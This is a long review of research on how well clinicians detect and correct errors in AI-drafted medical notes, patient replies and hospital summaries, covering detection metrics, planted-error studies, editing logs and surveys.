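*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* quotes the doctors' accuracy as 0.81 and 0.69, but these figures cover only the exam-based texts. Accuracy and detection rate measure different things, so comparing the 81% with the 25% to 35% from the message study does not show that doctors catch most errors when they try.

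Accuracy gives credit for leaving correct texts alone:

accuracy = (share of texts with an error × share of those flagged) + (share of texts without an error × share of those left alone)

A physician in the message study who sent all 18 drafts without reading them would be right about the 14 good drafts and wrong about the four bad ones. Their accuracy would be 78%, about the same as that of the MEDEC doctors, but their detection rate would be zero. A typical physician in the study, who fixed about one and a third of the four errors, would score 85% if they left all the good drafts alone. The rarer the errors are, the more accuracy overstates how well physicians catch them. If one draft in 100 had an error, a physician who never read any would be 99% accurate.

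About half the texts in MEDEC contain an error, so a doctor can't score well by calling every text correct. On the hospital notes, Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a text contained an error 76% of the time but gave the right sentence only 42% of the time. In 34% of the notes, the doctor correctly said that there was an error but picked the wrong sentence. In a clinic, the real mistake would have stayed in the note, and the doctor might have changed a correct statement.

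MEDEC's closest measure to a detection rate is the share of faulty texts in which a doctor identified the sentence containing the error. Doctor 1 scored between 60% and 73% across the five types of error. Doctor 2 scored between 63% and 76% on four types and 29% on infectious organisms, but the test set has only 18 texts of that last type. So the two doctors located roughly two-thirds of the errors, about twice the rate in the message study.

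A detection rate can also mislead if nobody counts false alarms. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, flagged at least 93% of the faulty MEDEC texts for every error type, more than either doctor. But it also flagged so many correct texts that its overall accuracy was only 67%.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, suggest using pairs of texts that differ by one sentence, one faulty and one correct, and giving credit only when the reader judges both correctly. This separates skill from a habit of saying "error", because a reader who flags everything scores zero. The same reader would get 0.67 out of 1 on F1, a common score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 AI models in their main test averaged less than that.

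Zhang and Beheshti tested only software, but people in an experiment on errors can easily develop the same habit. A test of reviewers therefore needs correct drafts as well as faulty ones, and researchers have to count the needless changes to the correct ones.

### Searching for errors and answering patients

The instruction to look for errors probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The MEDEC doctors had no other task and knew that any text might contain a mistake. A physician working through an inbox is trying to answer patients, and a draft may seem good enough to send. MEDEC mainly tests whether doctors can find errors, while a test of ordinary review also has to measure whether they check for them.

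The message study falls somewhere in between. Its physicians were writing replies, but they also knew they were reviewing AI drafts for researchers.

Outside experiments, clinicians check only part of what the software writes. In the survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals said they verified an average of 70% of AI-drafted content. Those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less, while those who had already seen errors tended to verify more. According to the paper, some of the gaps could be sensible if experienced users concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong. The survey can't distinguish such selective checking from complacency.

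These figures give a rough idea of how much an instructed test could overstate everyday performance. A clinician who checks 70% of the text and finds two-thirds of the errors in that part would find about 47% of all the errors. This assumes that errors are spread evenly through the text and that people accurately report how much they check, though they probably overstate it.

Still, the whole difference can't be attributed to the instruction, because MEDEC has different errors in different texts and only two doctors read them. A fair comparison would give the same drafts to two groups of clinicians and warn only one group that some drafts contained planted errors.

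Little other evidence is available to settle the matter. In August 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gathered published figures on how well people detect omissions and found four studies, including MEDEC, which contains no omissions. In one of the others, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, radiologists caught an average of 62% of missing words. Both tasks were easier than ordinary review of a draft.

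*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a growing body of research in which physicians often fail to recognise errors in AI-generated medical information. But tests of AI advice can't replace tests of drafts. In the trial in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, for example, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnostic suggestions, so they measured how physicians reason about a case rather than how they edit a text.

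### How far the one-in-three result applies

The message study gives the best available estimate of how many errors physicians miss when answering patients. But the study is small and artificial, and some of its limits tend to make the estimate too high while others tend to make it too low.

Serious errors were probably more frequent in the study than in real inboxes. Two of the 18 drafts had errors that concerned possible emergencies, whereas physicians in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, rated the potential harm of errors as high in only 5.3% of notes. The overall rate of faulty drafts, four of 18 (22%), would not be unusual for AI drafts if every mistake counted, since the census found a verified failure in 31% of scribe notes. Reviewers who rarely see a serious error have less reason to expect one, and those who have just caught one may read the next draft more carefully.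 Both effects would make detection lower in practice than in the study.

The study may underestimate how many errors doctors catch in their own clinics. No real patient was at risk, so the physicians had less reason to be careful. They also worked remotely, perhaps with distractions, and without the full patient record, which would have shown the correct name of the drug and perhaps a clue to the child's diabetes. But they knew that researchers would read their replies, and they had no other patients waiting, which could have made them more careful than usual.

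The detection rates also depend on which errors were planted. A physician could catch all four using ordinary medical knowledge and what was on the screen, without searching the chart for a kidney test or a colleague's earlier reply. Reviewers would probably catch fewer errors that require such a search, because they would have to suspect a problem before looking for it. They might catch a glaring error, such as a reply addressed to the wrong patient, more than 35% of the time. With only 20 participants, the rates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for five catches out of 20 runs from about 11% to 47%.

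All the physicians worked in one region, and it is unclear how that affected the result. Doctors elsewhere may have more experience with AI drafts. They may check more if they have seen drafts go wrong, as the survey suggests, or less if they have mostly seen good ones.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their replies without AI. The detection rate therefore shows how many errors in a draft survive review, but not how many of those errors physicians would have made on their own. A doctor working alone could have made the same typo or given the same vaccination advice. Some doctors would also have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach virus without a draft suggesting it, but we can't tell how many without a comparison group.

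## Errors that remain after clinicians edit

Researchers can have clinicians edit AI drafts that contain only naturally occurring errors, not planted ones, and then ask other clinicians to look for mistakes in the edited text. This comes closer to what patients are exposed to, because the next doctor reads the edited version. But the number of remaining errors doesn't give a detection rate by itself, since a final text without errors may have had few to begin with.

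Edited text is also harder to judge than a draft, because clinicians add information the model never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with the scribe vendor Abridge, analysed edits to a commercial scribe's notes in a collection of 30,000 American visits (*Actionable Feedback*, 2026). They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Many of these changes may be correct. A doctor might add a test result that has just arrived, or something a nurse mentioned. A rater who had only the transcript would count both as hallucinations, so raters need at least the chart.

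### Three minutes to edit a hospital summary

The most detailed study of this kind, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), used 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The admissions were from December 2023, and each lasted four to eight days. Each had two versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. The patient's own clinicians wrote one, and a tool built into Epic's record system drafted the other.

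Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, did the editing. A resident read the patient's chart, without the discharge narrative, for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each of the two versions. The versions came in random order, and nobody told the resident which was which. The aim was to make both complete, concise, cohesive and free of hallucinations.

| Average per hospital course | Model's version | Physicians' version |
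|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Share of text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |

The last row uses **edit distance**, the number of changes, counted here in characters, needed to turn the draft into the final text. Small and colleagues divided this number by the length of the draft or the final text, whichever was longer.

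They took the lighter editing as a sign that the model's versions were better to begin with. That may be right, but a resident who overlooks an error also leaves the text alone, so the percentages would look the same if the model's errors were harder to spot.

Eight senior hospital doctors who had not been involved before spent ten minutes with each patient's chart, then compared the two edited versions without knowing their origin. Two doctors judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the versions that began as model drafts more complete, by an average of 3 points on a scale from -10 to 10, but found no clear difference in conciseness, cohesion or overall quality.

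On hallucinations, the physicians' versions did better:

| Which edited version had fewer hallucinations? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 |
| Physicians' version, slightly | 43 |
| Physicians' version, significantly | 9 |
| Model's version | 19 |

The residents left more false statements in text written by the model than in text written by physicians, even though one of their four instructions was to remove such statements. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that model drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they make now.

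The senior doctors compared only edited versions and ranked them instead of counting mistakes, so the study does not show what share of errors the residents caught or how many remained in each summary. It also did not assess potential harm. A rating of "slightly" could mean one clumsy phrase or one wrong date, and the two raters of a pair often chose different points on the scale.

In group discussions, the raters put many of the hallucinations down to awkward language and to events in the wrong order. The errors of sequence have a known cause. The 2023 versions of GPT-4 could not take in a whole chart at once, so the tool worked in layers:

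1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, summarised each note of more than 500 characters.
2. GPT-4 combined those summaries into one for each day.
3. GPT-4 then summarised what had changed from each day to the next.
4. GPT-4 wrote the hospital course from the summarised admission note, the first day's summary and the daily changes.

Suppose a progress note from day four mentions an antibiotic that the team started on day two. A summary of that note might keep the drug but omit the start date, and the finished hospital course could then list the treatment as starting on day four. Nothing in the sentence would look wrong, so a resident with three minutes for the whole text would have to remember the date from the chart or look it up to correct the error.

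Newer models can read much more at once, which removes the need for this workaround, and NYU and Epic have since added citations to the drafts. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many errors of sequence today's drafts contain. It is more useful as evidence on whether hurried reviewers remove errors. But Small and colleagues concede that three minutes may have been too short and may have inflated the number of errors left behind. The residents also knew the patients only from ten minutes of reading, whereas a doctor on the ward has usually met the patient.

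### What six emergency physicians left out by themselves

Reviewers had much less to correct in the Seoul emergency department study mentioned earlier, which had a single hallucination. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested a small model built on Meta's Llama 3 and trained on real discharge cases from the hospital. Six emergency physicians first wrote their own discharge notes for 50 past cases. An hour later, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

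The audit of the drafts had also found six omissions, besides the invented splint and dressing, which all but one of the physicians removed. The researchers looked for the missing items in the notes that the six physicians had written without the model. Of the 36 notes checked (one per physician for each item), 21 (58%) left out the same item as the draft. The researchers concluded that these items were probably minor details and not critical to safety.

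This check helps separate two explanations for an omission left in a draft, which a plain count of omissions does not distinguish. The reviewer may have missed an error, or may have thought nothing was missing because they would not have written the item down themselves. The second explanation fits well in more than half of these cases.

That explanation doesn't fit the other 15 notes, where the physician had recorded the item and an hour later received a draft without it. Checking whether physicians put the item back would directly measure how well they notice omissions, but the audit compared the omissions only with the physicians' own notes, not with the edited drafts. Omissions shared by the draft and the physician's note aren't necessarily harmless either, because someone who writes a discharge note in about a minute will leave out some things that matter.

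Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been produced.

| Average rating | Physician's own note | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

On these figures, editing made the drafts slightly less correct. But the raters saw each unedited draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. In the ratings from the first viewing alone, the edited drafts were still more concise, but they no longer differed from the unedited ones in completeness or correctness.

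The physicians mostly shortened the drafts and did not make them measurably more accurate. There was only one hallucination in 50 drafts, an invented splint, so accuracy had little room to improve, and removing that error would hardly change the average. A hospital's quality ratings could therefore stay the same whether its doctors caught every rare, serious error or none.

The physicians also had an advantage that few reviewers have, since they had recently written their own note on each case.

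### Replies that follow the draft

Most of the physicians in Seoul ended up with notes worded more like the model's draft than like what they had written themselves. This may affect only the style of a discharge note, but in a reply to a patient, keeping the draft's wording can also mean keeping its advice.

In an early study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues examined the errors that remain after clinicians edit AI-drafted replies to cancer patients (*The effect of using a large language model*, 2024). They used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional patients with cancer, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic. GPT-4 also drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited the drafts until they were fit to send. Each handled 26 messages,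 which gave 156 assessments of the drafts.

In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. The usual problem was that the draft was wrong or unclear about how quickly the patient needed care. These ratings describe GPT-4's drafts in 2023, before anyone had edited them, so they don't measure how many errors remain after editing or how well current models perform.

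The comparison of the replies is less dated. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The mix of content in the edited replies was much the same as in the drafts and clearly different from that in the replies the oncologists wrote alone. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, but less often included instructions to come in or an explanation of what the doctor would do next.

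The oncologists also agreed with one another more on content when they had a draft, with agreement corrected for chance rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

This is not necessarily bad for patients. A doctor's 34-word reply leaves out much that a worried patient would want to know, and six oncologists who barely agree can't all be giving the best advice. The study had no correct answer for each message, so it can't distinguish cases where a draft usefully reminded the doctor of something from cases where it replaced the doctor's judgement. The worry is that a patient whom the doctor would have told to come in will instead get a long, sensible reply about managing at home.

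Drafts look better when other doctors judge the finished replies. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, worked with nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital in June and July 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, drafted answers to 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited the draft directly, and a third told the model in writing what to change. Two colleagues rated each answer without knowing how it was written.

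The raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of the drafts edited by instruction. These counts are small, but the average ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety were also better for the edited drafts. Length may explain some of the difference, since the answers from scratch averaged 90 characters and the directly edited ones 335. A short answer can be risky because of what it leaves out, and raters could probably guess which answers had begun as drafts.

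The doctors halved the number of harmful answers while changing only 34 of the 144 drafts (24%). They corrected some plain mistakes, including a draft that assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. They left other advice in because it was "not completely wrong". One surgeon let a draft tell patients that they could wash their hair after a week, although that surgeon would have said two weeks. A study that counts only clear errors would not count this advice, even though the patient's own surgeon disagreed with it.

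On five occasions, the model also failed to carry out a doctor's editing instruction as intended. For example, it removed the second sentence when asked to remove the third. The screen highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

Clinicians can also discard a bad draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports an automated count of errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, and the 1,438 they discarded averaged 0.69. Incomplete answers and wrong names were less common in the drafts they used, but failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common. That difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 drafts, so it is weak evidence that subtle errors get past clinicians more easily than obvious ones. The count covers the drafts as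 the model wrote them, so clinicians may have fixed some of the errors before sending.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

Doctors were signing notes produced by speech recognition software long before language models arrived. O'Kane and colleagues cite that technology's record as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. After review, the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%.

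Those figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. A professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the physician saw it, and the researchers compared every stage with a careful new transcription of the recording.

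| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 errors (91%). The physicians then cut the remaining 41 to 21 (49%). About 96% of the total reduction came before a physician saw the note.

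The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the transcriptionists had presumably already corrected the easiest errors. But the physicians had an advantage, because they had dictated these notes themselves and knew what they had meant to say.

Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them. When a word was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a conspicuous blank made of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these blanks, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note contained "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass".

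The drop to 7.8% is therefore a misleading precedent for AI scribes, at least where only the clinician checks the draft. The physicians' 49% is more relevant, and it falls between the one-third of errors that doctors fixed in the message study and the two-thirds that the MEDEC doctors located. Even 49% may be optimistic for a language model's drafts. Speech recognition often produces nonsense that an attentive reader can spot, such as "cereal" for "serial", but language models write fluent sentences, so their mistakes are more like the dictation error that turned "disagreed" into "did agree".

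### When the next summary repeats the error

After a clinician signs a note, software may use it as source material for another draft. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested in November 2026 what happens to a mistake at that point. They used 300 records of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public American database that predates language models, and changed one passage in each record:

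1. A model called Qwen3.8-27B reworded the passage without changing its meaning. This version served as the control.
2. The same model added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility.
3. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote a hospital course from each version.

Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as spread only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control. The diagnosis spread in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. For five other summarising models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always still presented the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a fact.

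Standard quality scores for the summaries barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only those scores would not notice the problem. A more capable model may not help either, since the two models that summarized the original records most accurately also repeated the added diagnosis most often. This may be because the instructions were to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it, and a good summary mentions a serious possibility that a doctor appears to have raised. Nothing in their input showed that the added diagnosis had not come from a doctor.

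A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated count on 22 of them. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be unsupported by the record, and most of the others reasonable. The headline percentages therefore include some possibilities that a doctor might have raised anyway. Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses spread, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to needless tests or a change in treatment. (Seven in 14 is not a rate of spread, because the researchers had chosen half of the pairs for showing it.)

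AI-written notes still had an effect when nobody had added a diagnosis, but it was smaller. Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until the summaries made up half the record. The accuracy rating of the final summary was 0.47 points lower, on a scale of 1 to 5, than when they inserted the same amount of text copied from the clinicians' notes. That difference is about half the variation between two runs of the same model.

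The experiment followed errors through only one round of summarising and used fairly small models that the researchers could run on their own computers. The added diagnoses nearly always used the formal names from billing codes, which clinicians seldom write. Clinicians might have caught some of the errors, but none edited the altered notes or the new summaries. The rates therefore apply to errors that a first review has missed, before any second review.

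That next review may be harder. The note about the woman with the sore knee said that she had no family history of stomach ulcers, which nobody had discussed. Suppose her doctor signs it, and a month later she is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. If a model repeats the statement in her discharge summary, the ward doctor can properly check the draft against the chart and still miss the error, because the same statement is in a note that a colleague signed.

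## What records of editing show in everyday use

Most of the studies so far were experiments with clinicians. Hospitals that use AI drafts also collect data on ordinary work, because the software logs what each user does. These logs cover far more drafts than any experiment, and clinicians have little reason to behave differently for a researcher. But the logs record only what clinicians did, so researchers have to infer whether anyone noticed an error.

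A health system can usually log three things:

- whether the clinician started from the draft or from a blank page
- when they opened the message or note, when they typed, and when they sent or signed the text
- the wording of the draft and of the final text, from which software can calculate how much changed

The software can't record whether a clinician is reading a draft. A draft may be open for two minutes because the clinician is checking it against the chart or because they are on the phone.

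### Twelve characters or one

The usual form of edit distance is Levenshtein distance, which Small and colleagues used for hospital summaries. It counts single-character insertions, deletions and replacements, and researchers often divide the count by the length of the longer text. Word overlap, a cruder measure, is the share of words in one text that also appear in the other.

Neither measure takes account of what a change means. Suppose a patient with diabetes should take 8 units of insulin before dinner, and a model drafts this reply:

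> Hi Ana, take 80 units of insulin before dinner.

A record that a clinician edited a draft doesn't show whether they caught an error in it. Suppose a drafted message gives ten times the correct dose of insulin, which can kill. One clinician might delete the extra zero and send the message. Another might find "Hi Ana" too casual, change it to "Good morning, Ana" and overlook the dose.

| | Deletes the zero | Rewrites the greeting |
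|---|---|---|
| Characters changed | 1 | 12 |
| Share of text changed | 2% | 21% |
| Draft words kept | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Overdose in the sent message | No | Yes |

The clinician who missed the overdose did twelve times as much editing as the other clinician measured by edit distance, but the same amount measured by word overlap.

### How clinicians use drafted replies

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted replies from the patient's message and parts of the chart, such as allergies and medication. The clinicians sent 919 replies and started 529 of them (58%) from the draft. Use ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics.

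Many clinicians then discarded most of the draft. Only 227 of the 529 replies, a quarter of all replies sent, matched the draft by 10% or more on BLEU-1, a word-overlap score. The 10% cutoff is imprecise, though. Replies below it had a median BLEU-1 score of 1% but scored 58% on ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap. The difference in length between drafts and replies can hardly explain this gap, so some clinicians in this group probably kept much of the draft.

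The hospital's logs also timed each reply:

| Median time in seconds | Blank reply | Draft, under 10% match | Draft, 10% match or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| From last opening the message to starting the reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| From starting the reply to sending it | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total | 157 | 171 | 153 |

The columns don't add up because each row has its own median. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but they took 19 seconds longer to begin. Total time did not clearly differ between the two.

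The extra 19 seconds are a little more than most people need to read a typical 53-word draft once, which suggests that many clinicians read the drafts before using them. That leaves almost no time to look anything up in the chart, although clinicians could have done that later, while editing.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take their results as a sign of safe use, but they did not measure errors in the drafts or in the replies that patients received. One of their examples shows why the amount of editing can't substitute for that measurement. A patient who had caught norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, up to three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician rewrote the whole reply and advised sending the sample four weeks after the virus. We can't tell from the text whether the clinician was correcting a mistake or preferred a wider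 margin.

American clinicians have used the drafts less. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. These professionals started from the draft in 19.4% of cases. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one.

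The professionals passed over about four drafts for every one they used, so that saving of 24 seconds disappears if they spent more than about six seconds on each unused draft. Nobody knows how long they spent. In TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the researchers concede that it is hard to tell whether people read drafts they don't use. They estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

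Other live pilots had similar results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. Guo and colleagues' scoping review of patient messaging found that time savings were inconsistent and that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

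### What Dartmouth observed and what it inferred

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented an analysis based on 146,000 patient messages, a far larger number than in any of the live pilots. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected the messages from the portal of a rural health system, each with the reply that a clinician had written between 2020 and 2024. But no clinician in the study edited an AI draft. The health system did not allow the researchers to use their models for live messages, so they estimated how much editing the drafts would need:

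1. A model drafted a reply to the patient's message.
2. A second model took each sentence of a clinician's own reply and looked for matching content in the draft.
3. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover sentences in the draft as text they would have to delete.

About 144,000 of the conversations served as training data. The main comparison used 400 messages, 100 of them semi-synthetic, with replies that clinicians wrote for the study. A separate test used 300 replies that clinicians had actually sent.

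The best model scored 0.26, where 1 means the draft needs no changes. The researchers interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. They also took 40 messages that three clinicians had each answered and scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another, which gave an average of 0.24. By this measure, a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best model's draft. Most of the predicted edits are therefore unlikely to correct errors, unless clinicians' replies are just as faulty.

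The comparison is more useful for showing how drafts differ from what clinicians write. An automated classifier found questions about symptoms in 36% of the clinicians' replies but only 2% of the drafts from models without special instructions or training. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of those drafts and 34% of the clinicians' replies.

According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies. But the study did not time anyone, and the university leaves measuring editing time to future work.

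One of the Dartmouth study's examples also shows the risk of inferring edits. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The model's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The study describes the physician as replacing the model's advice, but its method compares two replies written independently. A physician who saw the draft first might still have thought of pregnancy, or might have tidied up the advice about diet and sent it. The oncologists in Boston kept most of the content of GPT-4's drafts, even though they wrote very different replies on their own. If other clinicians behave similarly, the Dartmouth method overestimates how much they would change drafts and how many errors they would correct.

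### Notes that nobody edited

The largest set of logs for visit notes comes from Sweden. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues analysed how 1,295 clinicians, two-thirds of them general practitioners, used one scribe between April 2024 and October 2025. Three of the six authors work for the scribe's vendor, although a researcher without ties to it did the statistics.

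The median editing time was 93 seconds. But the 236,153 notes in the title are only those with recorded editing. The scribe had generated 376,596 notes, and the researchers excluded 138,196 with no recorded editing time, which is 37% of the total. (The paper also gives the unedited share as about 42%, which doesn't match these counts.)

The researchers could not determine what happened to the unedited notes. Some clinicians may have accepted the draft as it was. Others may have moved it into the patient's record and edited it there, where the scribe's log does not record changes, or discarded it and written their own. The vendor's system records which notes clinicians transfer to the record, but the researchers did not have that information for individual notes. The 37% could therefore reflect excellent drafts, careless clinicians or useless drafts.

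Sanmark and colleagues measured editing time as the interval between the first and last change to a note. This leaves out any reading before the first change or after the last one, and includes any interruption in between. A doctor who reads a note for three minutes and then deletes an extra zero with one keystroke has an editing time of zero, so some of the excluded notes could have contained a critical correction.

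Editing time also depends on things other than how careful the clinician is. Clinicians took about twice as long to edit on a phone as on a computer, probably because typing on a phone is slower.

Clinicians left 42.4% of notes unedited in their first two months with a scribe and 41.2% afterwards, and their median editing time stayed at about 84 seconds. This is mild evidence against growing complacency, but clinicians could have been skimming from the start, or could have come to edit for style more and for facts less over time.

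The unedited share varies a good deal between deployments. In the University of California, Davis, pilot, for example, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. It also varies between colleagues. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 drafted note sections with the final versions at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 207 clinicians by how many everyday terms for medical matters, such as "high blood pressure", they removed or added:

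| Group | Clinicians | Average net change in everyday terms per section | Sections with no net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy editors | 28 | 133 fewer | 1.7% |
| Moderate editors | 175 | 16.5 fewer | 5.5% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | None | 100% |

The four minimal editors are worth talking to, but the table does not prove that they failed to read their notes. The measure counts terms, so it would probably miss a corrected dose. The heavy editors were not necessarily the most careful either. Across all the notes, the number of everyday terms fell by 28% and the number of clinical terms by 29%, which suggests that much of the editing just shortened the notes.

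### What clinicians change, and why

Reading the edits gives a better idea of their purpose than counting them. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes that two commercial AI scribes had drafted and 73 clinicians at the same university had edited. They grouped the changes into 713 edits and labelled each edit with one or more topics.

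| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Everyday words swapped for medical ones, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians correct the medical content of drafts as well as the wording. In one example, a draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician corrected this to 500 mg by changing only a few characters.

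But most of these labels do not distinguish corrections from additions. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as an edit to a symptom, whether the scribe missed a detail the patient mentioned or the doctor remembered it from an earlier visit. The eight people who labelled the edits agreed only moderately (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). They compared the drafts with the final notes, not with recordings of the visits, so they could not count errors that clinicians had overlooked.

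Some of the same researchers then interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine, mostly frequent users of the scribe, about why they edit its drafts (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 26 |
| Make it precise and complete enough for the specialty | 25 |
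| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Correct wrong facts, misheard words or the wrong speaker | 17 |

Fewer clinicians mentioned plain mistakes than any other reason for editing. This understates how often clinicians look for errors, because the second reason includes filling in omissions, such as symptoms the patient had denied. Still, many edits had other purposes. An oncologist added details of a consent discussion because billing rules required them, and a neurosurgeon made sure the history listed enough weeks of physical therapy to satisfy an insurer.

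The mistakes they did describe could be serious. One scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the conversation ended up in the note.

Edits that change how certain a note sounds are especially hard to classify. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that clinicians' edits added words such as "likely" more often than they removed them. Some clinicians in the interviews complained that the scribe stated a diagnosis as definite when they had said "possibly". Adding "likely" in that case corrects an error. Others said they hedge to protect themselves in case a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

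A hospital that wants to count caught errors could use the distinctions that Jeong and colleagues draw when choosing edits for training models. They separate changes to clinical content from changes of style, changes supported by the model's input from unsupported ones, and shared standards from personal taste. If a change corrects a fact or restores a missing one, and the recording supports it, that is good evidence that the clinician caught an error. Other changes may be catches too, but this can't be confirmed from the text alone.

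### How often clinicians say they check

Software can't log reading, so researchers can ask staff about it instead. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed staff at a Romanian teaching hospital between January and March 2026. The researchers invited 315 people and analysed answers from 126, including doctors, nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Nine in ten of those 56 used ChatGPT, mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries, so the results describe people who chose a general chatbot themselves. They may not apply to a scribe that a hospital has bought and trained its staff to use.

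Users in the survey said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and they may have skimmed the rest. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points.

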